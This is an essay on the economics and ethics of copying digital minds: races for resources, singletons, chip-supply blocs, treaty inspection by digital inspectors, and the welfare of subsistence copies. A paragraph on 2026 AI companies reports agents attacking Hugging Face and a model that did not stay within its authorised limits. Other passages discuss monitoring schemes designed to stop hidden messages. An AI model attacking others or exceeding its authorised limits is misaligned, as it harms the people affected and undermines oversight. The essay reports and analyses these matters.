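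Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), proposed a more general version of the reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano 2019). He considered AIs with aims that people don't share, and assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that wins about as much flexible influence, which its owners can later use for whatever they turn out to want. If the same holds for digital minds, a restrained lineage with a tenth of the world's wealth can make the same investments as the free copiers and keep its tenth.

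Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument, and Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on such questions, raised several objections. One is that people also care about the present. Christiano had accepted that those who care less about the long term will end up with less influence over it, but he regarded this as a one-time loss. For example, a lineage that started with a tenth of the wealth, spent half of its share at once and then grew as fast as its rivals would have about 5% from then on. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value if people would, on reflection, have wanted to save more.

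Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy that was too subtle for them to understand. This might be a problem for humans, or for emulations competing against much cleverer AIs. It is less of one between two lineages of similar ability, especially as buying hardware and reinvesting the profits isn't subtle. Christiano worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with different aims because it seemed a good idea at the time.

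Christiano had argued in an earlier essay that selection might even favour such planning. In a passage that a commenter quotes under Mati_Roy (2020), *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?*, he argues that natural selection favours patience. He expects that the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then, and that purely selfish preferences will eventually die out. This fits the models of saving in which exact copies should be very patient once growth has slowed.

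But a patient lineage need not be kind or love art. One that wants only to fill the galaxy with its own copies is patient too. *Should we expect the future to be good* restates Christiano's earlier argument in terms of people who care about the long term, rather than altruists, because one of its premises would otherwise be much less plausible. The paper challenges all three premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about whether the future will be good. Selection for patience would help restrained lineages only if they were patient.

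### When waiting fails

Waiting is worthwhile only if the race for unclaimed stars ends. If it went on for ever, any delay in each generation would eventually be too much. A lineage that loses a day per generation is three light-years behind after 100,000 years, but about 30,000 light-years behind after a billion. By then its rivals would have had plenty of time to spread sideways and cut it off. In practice, the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how far behind the lineage can fall. To finish within one star of the front after three billion light-years, it could delay by only about three seconds per generation. But a lineage that ends up many stars behind at the outer edge can still hold most of what it claimed along the way.

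A race can also continue after everything has an owner. If neighbours can take each other's property, each has to keep spending on defence, and a lineage that switches to leisure becomes the easiest to rob. Distance protects colonies around different stars, if Hanson is right about the cost of invasion, but it doesn't protect two lineages that rent space in the same data centre. They can safely switch to leisure only when somebody can guarantee their property.

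Some aims can't be postponed. A person who wants to spend the next ten years with friends gets nothing from a promise that distant successors will have friends. Someone who wants to relieve suffering that is happening now can't leave that to successors either. A lineage may also hold back because it thinks it wrong to create minds that live in poverty. Its aim is restraint itself, which it can't put off until the competition is over, because competing by copying would mean creating a great many such minds. It could protect its share of wealth by lending to other lineages instead, but it would then be funding the copies it objects to.

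The length of the wait also matters. If the economy doubled every month, a race for the solar system's energy would end in less than four years, and many people would gladly work that long for a large share of the energy. A race across the galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years, and the minds that finish it may be nothing like those that started it.

The danger that seems hardest to rule out is that minds that do nothing but compete for a very long time may come to like it, or forget why they were competing. Suppose each new colony has a one in a thousand chance of losing the original plan. After 100,000 years, or about 3,300 generations in the example, fewer than 4% of the colonies would still intend to stop. If the chance were one in a million, 99.7% would. Careful checking can keep a written plan intact for that long, but it doesn't stop the colonists' own aims from drifting.

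Selection also works against the plan, though weakly if its followers race as hard as everyone else. It becomes stronger near the end of the race, when they have to decide when to stop. Followers who stop too soon leave stars for others to take, and those who have forgotten the plan avoid this loss because they never stop.

Even a lineage that remembers its plan perfectly loses by racing, because it has to use up resources as fast as its rivals do. If racing used up nine-tenths of everything worth having, a lineage with a tenth of the remainder would own 1% of the original total. Every lineage with plans for afterwards would do better if they all agreed to slow down, but one that slowed down alone would fall behind.

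## Is a single world authority the only way to impose restraint?

Lineages that would all gain by slowing down together need a way to ensure that none speeds up, and Bostrom argued that only a singleton could provide it. He wanted it to tax the most competitive minds rather than ban them, because many do useful work, and to subsidise the minds whose way of life he wanted to preserve. A tax could also limit copying. In the example of the contract lawyers, where free copying pushes the hourly wage from $20 down to the $1 rent, a tax of $3 an hour on each copy would stop the fall at $4, with 25 copies for each original lawyer instead of 400. The tax would also raise $75 an hour per original lawyer.

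The tax works only if copies can't move to a country that doesn't charge it. Even if a country could stop them from leaving, it would still have fewer workers than a neighbour without the tax, and probably less output to reinvest.

### Selection between governments

This is why Bostrom thought selection would start again among governments, at the expense of those that restrain their members. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a possible precedent. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves.

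Modern countries seem to have more freedom than that. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer and that the restrictions probably slowed their growth. They can do this partly because growth rates don't differ much. If one country grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, the ratio between the sizes of their economies takes about 71 years to double. Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. Incomes can't rise forever on fixed resources, and at present technology changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to spread before the next change.

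Digital minds could make the differences in growth much larger. Suppose a restrained bloc of countries has 90% of the world's hardware and lets it grow by 50% a year, while a free bloc has the other 10% and doubles its hardware every year. The free bloc's hardware grows by a third each year relative to the restrained bloc's, so the two are equal after about 7.6 years, and after another 7.6 years the free bloc has 90%. When the two are equal, the restrained bloc has 22 times as much hardware as it had at the start, so its people may not notice that anything is wrong.

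If they do notice, they may drop their limits early, as Bostrom warned. In the example, a restrained bloc keeps its 90% share if it switches to free copying immediately. Its share falls to 87% if it waits one year and to 68% if it waits five. A large bloc therefore loses little from a short delay. A bloc that starts level with its rival is under more pressure to switch quickly, since one year of restraint would cut its share from 50% to 43%.

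AI companies came under similar pressure in 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). But OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These cases are weak evidence about copying, because the companies were deciding whether new models were safe, not limiting how many copies of a profitable model they ran. OpenAI's two-week pause was also too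 short to show whether rivals gain when a company pauses.

### How much the word "singleton" covers

The claim that only a singleton can control evolution is partly true by definition. Bostrom uses the term broadly, to include a self-enforcing moral code or a stable alliance of leading powers. In the online discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one commenter points out that a monopolies commission able to overcome any local challenge would also count, and another agrees. If every arrangement that reliably stops free copying counts as a singleton, then free copying can't be stopped without one.

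This breadth makes the proposal less alarming. Bostrom says that a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disrupts anybody's life. It could allow risky experiments because it would keep the power to step in later. But it would have to stay in control of lineages that had left for other stars. He suggests giving every colonist a desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require colonists to pass that desire on to their offspring. Checks on new colonists would get stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of a defection approached zero.

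Those checks would have to improve quickly. If the chance that a new colony defects starts at 1% and halves with each generation, a single line of descent has less than a 2% chance of ever defecting. But if the number of colonies doubles each generation, the expected number of new defectors stays the same. To reduce that number, the chance per colony has to fall by more than half each generation. Bostrom adds that a singleton could delay colonisation until it was confident that the checks would work.

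It is hard to say how likely a singleton is. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) reports that Bostrom thought one would probably form eventually, and points to a long history of small units joining into larger ones, such as cells into animals and tribes into nations. Assadi describes the same trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

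Bostrom also claims that the limits must apply to everyone who could outgrow those who accept them. The example of the two blocs suggests that this is too strong.

### When a majority is enough

The restrained bloc doesn't have to govern the free one. If it can hold the free bloc's hardware growth to its own rate of 50% a year or less, it will keep at least 90% of the hardware. The free bloc can still make its own laws and copy as many minds as its hardware will run.

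One way to do this is to charge outsiders more for chips. Suppose a unit of hardware costs $1 to make and earns $1 a year, and the free bloc reinvests all its income. If it can buy hardware at cost, it doubles every year. If the restrained bloc makes all the chips and charges outsiders $2, the free bloc can add only half a unit for each one it owns, so it grows by 50% a year. But it won't pay $2 if it can build its own factories. If it learns to make hardware for $1.50, it grows by 67% a year and draws level after about 21 years.

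The larger bloc might also grow faster simply because it is larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens once AI can do all mental and physical work. More output then pays for more AI workers, who produce still more output and invent better technology. In its simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has, after time t,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

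where k is a constant. At any moment, an economy with twice the output grows twice as fast. This can't continue for long, because the formula makes output infinite at a fixed date, but while it lasted, size would make up for a lot of restraint. A bloc nine times as large as its rival could give up half of its growth and still grow four and a half times as fast. It would lose ground only if it gave up more than eight-ninths.

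That advantage exists only if the blocs are largely separate. Countries that trade heavily tend to grow as a unit, so Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half.

The bloc would also have to keep its technology to itself, and Forethought is unsure that it could. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German factories. The robots those factories built would be in Germany, and so would the next generation. A government could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to China. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology.

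A restrained bloc would need the same discipline from its chipmakers, who could earn a great deal by selling at a discount to those who copy freely. Unlike the country in the post, the bloc could copy the free bloc's inventions, but this wouldn't fully make up for having fewer minds at work.

A majority can also split. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might never join, unless they shared an ideology or could commit to not splitting again. In the two-bloc example, the restrained bloc loses its majority if members with four-ninths of its hardware leave. They might well want to leave, since each could grow faster outside the bloc.

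### Acting before the others pull ahead

A majority has to use its power before it loses it. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start in using AI to improve AI. The rest of the world might stop it by attacking or blockading it, but the commenter wasn't sure a blockade would work.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated how well a bloc that has fallen behind can hold back the leader. In each of 4,000 races between two economies, one side began with a temporary advantage in technology, hardware and the use of AI. In about a fifth of the races, the follower would eventually catch up. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

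Sytsma then reran those very unequal races, but had the follower act once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. In one version, the follower cut the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its hardware growth. In another, it limited where the leader could sell its AI. The results depended heavily on whether AI progress sped itself up, as it did in 96% of the unequal races.

| Follower's policy (medium strength) | 100-fold gap prevented when AI progress speeds itself up | 100-fold gap prevented otherwise |
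|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and hardware | 6% | 68% |
| Restrict markets | under 1% | 15% |

When AI progress sped itself up, the strongest restrictions on chips and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, but only 12% of the time if it waited until the leader was five times as rich.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew the model's settings at random from very wide ranges and had to assume how much each policy would slow the leader. The races also don't include restraint. But the results do suggest that a bloc with 90% of the hardware should not wait until its share falls to 20% before deciding to limit chip sales.

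Such a bloc would have a motive to act early if its members cared about the long run. Christiano, quoted by Tomasik, suggests that people who care about the long run could work with others to stop a rival's expansion instead of matching it. Tomasik finds this plausible but still expects compassion for the powerless to remain a minority value, because companies and governments can also plan ahead.

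### Three conditions

Assadi names three conditions that could, in principle, stop competition from pushing the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The first is a world government. The second is coordination among many separate powers that is strong enough to prevent actions that would give one of them an advantage. The third is a defensive advantage so strong that each power can ignore its competitors.

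If competition will decide the future when all three are missing, the probability of that outcome is at least the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, times the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither. If each of these is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%. Assadi argues that a person must be very confident about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger, but doesn't argue for any particular number.

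A majority that controls the supply of chips is hard to classify in this scheme. It might count as strong coordination, but the outsiders it restrains have not agreed to anything. Leaving it out makes the minimum too high. If such a majority had a 50% chance of succeeding when everything else had failed, the 12.5% would fall to 6.25%.

There is no sharp line between a world government and strong coordination. Assadi is unsure whether the United States of the 1780s, a loose confederation, was one state or many. For a limit on copying, what the arrangement is called matters less than whether its members can trust each other to keep to the limit.

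### Treaties that members can trust

Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split whatever they are disputing 60 to 40 and avoid the war. But as Assadi points out, the split would make the stronger country even stronger, and it could then demand more. Two blocs that want to limit copying have the same problem, since either could break the agreement once it gained an advantage.

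One suggestion, first made for climate treaties, is for each country to hand over a large deposit that it loses if it cheats. A fixed sum wouldn't work for long between fast-growing economies. If a country's wealth grows by 50% a year, a deposit equal to half of it at the start will equal less than 7% of it after five years. Countries could deposit shares in their own hardware instead, so that the penalty grew with the economy. They would still need someone to hold the shares, and no country could be able to bribe or conquer that holder.

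Shulman proposed an inspection method that only digital minds could use to detect cheating. He imagined two states that distrust each other, each run by a superorganism made up of copies of a different mind. They sign a treaty and enforce it with joint inspection teams, which include copies from every lineage in the ruling coalition. The teams can go anywhere and examine anyone.

A state would normally refuse to let a rival's inspectors in, for fear that they would steal military secrets. In Shulman's scheme, the inspectors run inside a program whose code everybody can read, which protects them from tampering. All members can check the signals the inspectors receive. Each inspector can raise the alarm independently, but messages to the outside must be public and too short to hide a code. The inspectors also regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they have seen.

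A team of inspectors from several lineages is much harder to corrupt than a team from one. If a cheat had a 10% chance of fooling an inspector from any lineage, and these chances were independent, it would have one chance in 100,000 of fooling all five inspectors from five different lineages. Adding more copies from the same lineage would help much less, because a trick that fools one will probably fool the others.

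Code that everyone can read may still contain hidden flaws put there on purpose. Assadi quotes an account of a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to look correct to expert judges but secretly give false results. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

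Inspection might also slow growth. Shulman noted that a state could assign a loyal copy to watch each of its other residents, but half of its minds would be guards. One inspector for every hundred residents would take up only about 1% of the hardware. With either ratio, the other members must also be able to stop a cheat once it is detected, by cutting off its power or chips or by using force.

Shulman thought his scheme could grow to include many superorganisms and become a singleton, which would make it an example of what Bostrom was asking for rather than an alternative. But a smaller version covering only the largest hardware producers might be enough if they could keep everyone else's growth below their own.

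### Fishing villages and fast minds

Digital minds might not need inspectors from a central authority to keep their numbers down. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often manage shared resources themselves, although Hardin thought they needed either the state or private property. Assadi retells her example of Alanya, in Turkey, where fishers worried about overfishing in the 1970s. They agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered places, far enough apart that nobody spoiled a neighbour's catch. Each licensed fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved one place along each day.

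The fishers monitored the system themselves. Anyone who took somebody else's place would meet the person whose turn it was, who had good reason to complain. Assadi also mentions farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have avoided overusing common land for centuries without help from the state. Hardin was wrong if he thought that appeals to conscience and state coercion were the only choices.

But copies multiply much faster than fishing boats. If a cheat starts with one illicit copy and doubles the number every three days, it has a million after two months. A group that discussed its rules once a season, as a fishing village might, would respond far too late. Minds that run 100 times as fast as humans could meet sooner, since they would have the equivalent of 300 days to think during each doubling, but the illicit copies would run just as fast.

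Machines would be easier to count than minds. A lineage can double its numbers every three days only while it can find spare computers, and new ones take much longer to build. Members could therefore license hardware, much as Alanya limited fishing licences. A lineage that doubled its copies would have no right to more machines, so each copy would have to run at half speed. Licensing would limit the total number of minds only if there were also a minimum speed, but it would prevent a lineage from gaining hardware just by copying itself.

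Competition between communities is a bigger obstacle. A village that overfished its own waters would soon have caught less and become poorer, but a bloc that copies freely becomes richer and could eventually buy or seize what its restrained neighbours have. Ostrom's cases show that a group can restrain its own members without a ruler, which helps explain how a local power might work, but they don't show that such a power would survive next to a rival that profits from having no limits.

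Countries have also reached worldwide agreement without a world government. Assadi cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. But a country can replace the gas in its refrigerators and keep growing. A limit on copying slows growth, which gives members a much stronger reason to cheat and outsiders a stronger reason to stay out.

### Holding out alone

A restrained power that can't reach an agreement might still keep its way of life if defence is much easier than attack. Assadi suggests hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands, once had this advantage. Farmers had taken most good land on the major continents but did not yet have ships that could reach the islands.

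Weapons can have a similar effect. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi notes that its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. If the restrained bloc in the example could hold out against a rival 20 times its size, it would be safe for about 18 years. Each tenfold increase in the size of rival it could resist would add only eight more years. If each bloc's growth rate stayed constant for 45 years, the free bloc would be about 47,000 times as large as the restrained one.

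Nuclear deterrence might also fail against a superorganism. Shulman imagined a surprise attack that would destroy a rival completely but provoke a counterattack that killed 90% of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own survival would not risk it. Members of a superorganism might see the loss as no worse than the copies they delete every day, since they could make new copies once they had rebuilt the hardware. At one doubling a month, recovery would take a little over three months.

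A defensive advantage therefore has to be enormous, or the race has to end soon. Such an advantage also protects only what a power already has. As Forethought points out, nearly all of the sun's energy misses the Earth, so a bloc that was safe at home could still lose most of that energy to whoever reached it first. The restrained bloc would do better to settle who owns that energy while it still has 90% of the hardware. It might then claim a large share of it, but it would have to be able to defend that claim for years before it could use the energy.

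## Is subsistence bad enough to justify global control?

The obvious justification for stopping other lineages from copying is that free copying does harm. Hal Finney made this argument to Hanson on the Extropians mailing list in July 2000. He supposed that every upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. But each upload would be willing to make one or two copies of itself, and every new copy would lower the wages of the rest. The uploads could all decide sensibly and still end up in the world they liked less, while people who had never uploaded benefited.

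Hanson replied that a firm with a better product hurts its competitors, but nobody counts that as a net loss, and adding workers is no different. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning a harm that affects others only through prices. Suppose 100 lawyers earn $20 an hour and one extra copy lowers the wage to $19.90. The lawyers lose a total of $10 an hour, and their clients save the same amount. The new copy also does almost $20 worth of work an hour on a machine that rents for $1.

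On Hardin's overgrazed pasture, by contrast, the whole herd yields less, and nobody gains what the other herdsmen lose.

Hanson is right that falling wages are mostly a transfer from uploads to their customers, so long as copies pay for their own hardware. Real waste occurs when someone else pays for it, or when copies compete for something that nobody owns, as in the race for unclaimed stars. But Finney's complaint was about what happens to the uploads, and the transfer still leaves them worse off.

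Hanson had argued in 1994 that highly copied uploads must prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, since that is what they chose. But suppose other lineages have already pushed the wage down to $2. A lawyer who then copies herself shows that she thinks a life on $2 is better than no life, but not that she prefers this world to the one where lawyers earned $20, because nobody offered her that. A copy can also compete with its original for clients immediately. Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, objected to Hanson's comparison with parents because parents don't expect to compete with their children.

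Hanson also told Finney that some redistribution would leave every creature better off, upload or not. In the lawyer example, free copying replaces one lawyer earning $20 an hour with 400 earning $1 each, and the owners of capital gain $380 an hour. Paying the original the $19 she lost would take only 5% of the owners' gain, though nothing in the market makes them pay it. Raising all 400 copies to $20 would take $7,600 an hour, but total output is only $800. So Hanson's claim holds if a copy's life is compared with never having existed, but not if it is compared with living on the original's old income.

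### What would a poor copy's life be like?

If the copies would otherwise not exist, the case for global control depends heavily on whether their lives are good. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argued that being poor is nothing like being a slave. Most people who ever lived were poor. A poor emulation would work long hours but need not feel hunger, cold, sickness or pain, and its surroundings could look luxurious to us. A reader replied that comfort would last only as long as it didn't distract from work, because minds indifferent to comfort would outcompete the rest. Hanson accepted this condition but thought it left plenty of room for luxury.

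Whether such minds would enjoy working nearly all the time is an open question. Bostrom's book, as the reading group summarises it, gives reasons for and against. Employers would probably select people who like work, and many present causes of unhappiness, such as injury, would be gone. But happiness would have to help minds work harder, or at least not hinder their work. Many copies might also exist only for a single task, and it is unclear how much being switched off afterwards would matter to them.

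A digital mind's willingness to be copied is poor evidence about whether its life is good. Selection favours minds that agree to be copied on bad terms, whatever makes them agree. Some may love the work, while others may dread being switched off or have had their motives adjusted until they agreed. The evidence gets weaker the longer selection continues.

Bostrom described two bleak futures. In the first, which he called the Mindless Outsourcers, researchers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that rarely does accounts gets rid of its own arithmetic module and rents a better one when needed. Then it does the same with language, and eventually with decisions about its own life. Uploads that outsource in this way outcompete those that insist on doing everything themselves. The economy may end up as a network of efficient modules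 with no conscious beings in it.

Bostrom compared the parts of this network to corporations, which are complicated and capable but, most people assume, feel nothing. A world made up entirely of such things would be "uninhabited", however rich. He thought this might not happen, because modules might work well only if engineers tailored them to each other, in which case something like a whole human mind could remain the most efficient arrangement. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident that it would.

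In the second future, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but do only repetitive work, perhaps to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help digital minds earn enough to cover their running costs.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt the hopeful reply that such things could survive as advertising. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can grow one, and a mind might similarly show off its abilities by writing poetry. But first, much of this display in nature is for attracting mates, which uploads don't need. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give customers better information than a poem would. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their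 own property.

### Many poor lives or fewer good ones

People who agree about what a copy's life would be like can still disagree about whether to allow so many copies. James Hughes, a bioethicist, called Hanson's forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and the two argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson protested that he had been forecasting, not advocating. But he did think it good to create lives worth living, just as he was glad that others had created him. He therefore saw preventing vast numbers of uploads as a serious drawback of keeping wages high. Hughes answered that only existing people have rights, so nobody wrongs a possible upload by not making it, and he saw no objection to controlling how uploads reproduce.

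One of the laws Hughes suggested would make every upload spend at least 30% of its computing time on its own enrichment. In the lawyer example, a copy under such a law would still owe $1 in rent for every hour it runs, but it could earn that money only during the hours it works. Copying would therefore stop at a higher wage, with the drawback that fewer copies would exist.

| Free time | Copies per original lawyer | Output, compared with before copying |
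|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 times |
| 30% | 280 | 14 times |
| 50% | 200 | 10 times |
| 75% | 100 | 5 times |

Someone who cares about average welfare will prefer the bottom row, as long as free time is better than work. Someone who cares about total welfare may prefer the top row, depending on how work feels. If an hour of work is worth at least half as much to a copy as an hour of free time, the total is highest with 400 copies and no free time. If work is neither good nor bad, the total is highest with 200 copies that are free half the time. If an hour of work is as bad as a free hour is good, it is highest with 100 copies. If nobody is conscious, the total is zero in every row, so Hanson's appeal to the number of lives doesn't work against the Mindless Outsourcers.

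(These sums leave out the owners and customers, who do best under free copying, and they assume that wages fall with the square root of the number of workers.)

Each way of counting has an awkward consequence. Adding up welfare implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, though Hanson told Hughes it had never seemed repugnant to him. Averaging implies that it is bad to create a mind with a wonderful life if everyone else's life is slightly more wonderful, even if the new mind affects nobody else. Hughes's position avoids both problems for minds that nobody ever makes. But it doesn't determine how many minds to make, and once a copy exists, its welfare counts as much as anyone's.

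Neither sum fully captures Bostrom's second future. He could grant that the workers were mildly content and still think that a universe without love, jokes or art had lost most of what mattered. A reader of Hanson's blog made the same point with a machine that wants only to clean houses. The machine might be happy, and letting it clean might not wrong it. But a hunter-gatherer would recognise families and love in our world, and would find nothing to care about in a future of empty, spotless houses.

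The word "poor" is ambiguous when minds can be copied. A million copies with $1,000 each are poor individually, but as a family they have a billion dollars. When Hughes called for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson asked whether this family should pay or receive. Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately because they diverge quickly. Hughes wondered whether a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

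### Enforcing a limit

Bostrom prefers taxes to bans, but how much a tax helps the copies depends on how the government spends it. The $3 tax in the earlier example holds lawyers' wages at $4 an hour, but each copy still has only $1 left after paying it. If the government gave the $3 back to the copies in cash, lenders would finance more copies, and wages would fall to $1 again. It could instead spend the money on something the copies can't use to repay a loan, such as free time. The tax from each working copy would rent machines for three more that aren't working. The bottom row of the table shows the result, which is 100 copies that are free three-quarters of the time.

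Hanson gave Hughes an example of why a minimum wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers would have to pay them $1 million a year. He could instead make 10,000 copies of himself, who wouldn't complain, and pay only $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an upload efficiently, and no country could be allowed to become a "free wage zone". Hanson doubted that any regulator could hold uploads' pay above about ten times its unregulated level.

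Hughes agreed that enforcement would have to be global but was less worried about the cost. He noted that catching every speeding driver would take a vast number of police officers, while a tracker in each car could do it cheaply. Whether people would accept that much surveillance was a question for democratic debate.

A modest tax is easier to defend than a high minimum wage because it gives people less reason to cheat. In the tax example, a hidden worker costs a quarter as much as a legal one, whereas John Smith's copies cost a hundredth as much. It would also be less intrusive to count machines than to read minds. So Bostrom's reply that a singleton could be a minimal structure is reasonable as far as the singleton's aims go. But even an authority with one narrow aim would need to know where nearly all the world's powerful computers were and what they were doing.

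### When nobody is left outside

An authority with that much knowledge could use it for other purposes. Bostrom himself warned in 2004 that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, though he treated the question of what to promote now as a separate one. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan explained how this could happen.

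Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but most of them didn't last long. Caplan argues that this was partly luck. He writes that the Soviet and Maoist systems had not become unworkable before they changed course, since both regimes were most secure when they were starving millions of people. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then relaxed the terror, largely because people near the top could see that freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from learning this by isolating the country, but it would then fall behind its neighbours. A world government would not face this trade-off, because there would be no other countries to envy or fall behind.

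Caplan also listed inventions that might solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that detect secret doubters, drugs that make people docile, and treatments that stop leaders from ageing. He had biological humans in mind, but most of this would be nearly routine for digital minds. A ruler could keep backups and never die, fill the government with copies of one loyal official, and test a copy of anyone under suspicion. Bostrom and Shulman proposed similar methods to keep colonists law-abiding and treaty inspectors honest. These methods could probably preserve a bad constitution as well, if they can preserve a good one for millions of years.

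Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. He called these numbers guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

They still allow a rough comparison. Suppose such a tyranny would be exactly as bad as the futures Bostrom describes, and a single world state would be certain to prevent those futures. On Caplan's figures, creating the state would reduce the total danger only if free copying had more than about a 25% chance of leading to one of them. If the state had only an even chance of preventing them, the threshold would be about 50%. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely free copying is to lead to such a future. Someone who agrees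 with Hanson that a world of poor copies is rather good would set the threshold even higher.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than the present arrangement. Caplan replied in a footnote that any world government would probably start out democratic, but he worried that it might later decay, with no free country left to provide a safety valve. He also thought that an agency with a narrow mission could gain broader powers. A world environmental agency strong enough to do its job, for example, would end up running much of its members' economic policy. An agency that rationed computers among digital minds would control the size of both the workforce and the population.

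The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could not "vote with their feet" against a bad world regime. Digital minds would lose more than humans from this, because they could otherwise move to another country in seconds. But Hughes (2008) pointed out in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that anarchy, like government, has risks. Caplan partly agreed, writing that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he objected that people have too often believed in such a doom when doing nothing would have been better.

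Caplan and Bostrom describe the same competition between governments. Caplan values it because governments that want to keep workers and capital have to treat people well, while Bostrom fears it because governments that protect leisure or limit copying fall behind. Both can be right, because competition pushes governments to look after workers who are scarce and able to leave, but gives them much less reason to look after those whom anyone can copy.

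### Slavery and cultural drift

Hanson has since raised a different objection to control. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world's dominant culture is drifting into habits that will ruin it, because there is too little variety and selection among cultures. He expects world population to start falling within decades and innovation to pause for a long time. A few centuries later, small groups with large families, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, would take over. Digital minds that multiplied freely could prevent this by bringing back strong selection, if they arrive within the roughly 70 years of innovation he thinks are left.

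To him, therefore, people who want to keep digital minds servile and stop their cultures from diverging from ours are proposing something that "looks a lot like slavery." He separately charges that people who want strong limits on everyone's reproduction would leave cultural drift unchecked and trust governments to manage it.

There is a strong case for calling it slavery to dictate what digital minds want or whom they work for. That case doesn't apply to a limit on copying alone, which restricts a mind's freedom to reproduce but leaves it free in other ways. In practice, though, it is hard to limit copying without also controlling minds in these other ways. For example, Bostrom's plan to give space colonists a built-in desire to obey is the kind of control over descendants that Hanson objects to. Free copying doesn't rule out slavery either, since lenders and employers could shape minds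 at least as thoroughly as a government could.

The argument about drift is more speculative. Selection keeps cultures good at spreading, whether or not they are good in other ways. In Bostrom's example, a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that an improvement. Hanson could answer that a culture which can't sustain itself won't preserve anything else we value. That is true, but it justifies only some selection, not the strongest possible kind. Under a cap on the total number of machines, lineages could still try different customs, succeed or fail in business and imitate what worked. But if the machines always went to the highest bidder, the pressure towards joyless work would return. An authority that wanted to prevent both cultural decay and joyless work would have to keep adjusting how much competition it allowed, and Hanson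 doubts that governments can do this.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are factual. Experiments with early emulations might show whether minds that work nearly all the time can enjoy their work, and whether they work better when they do. The history of governments is relevant, but only loosely, to Caplan's probabilities and to Hanson's claim that cultures decay without selection. Whether an efficient network of modules would be conscious is also a factual question, but there is no agreed test for consciousness.

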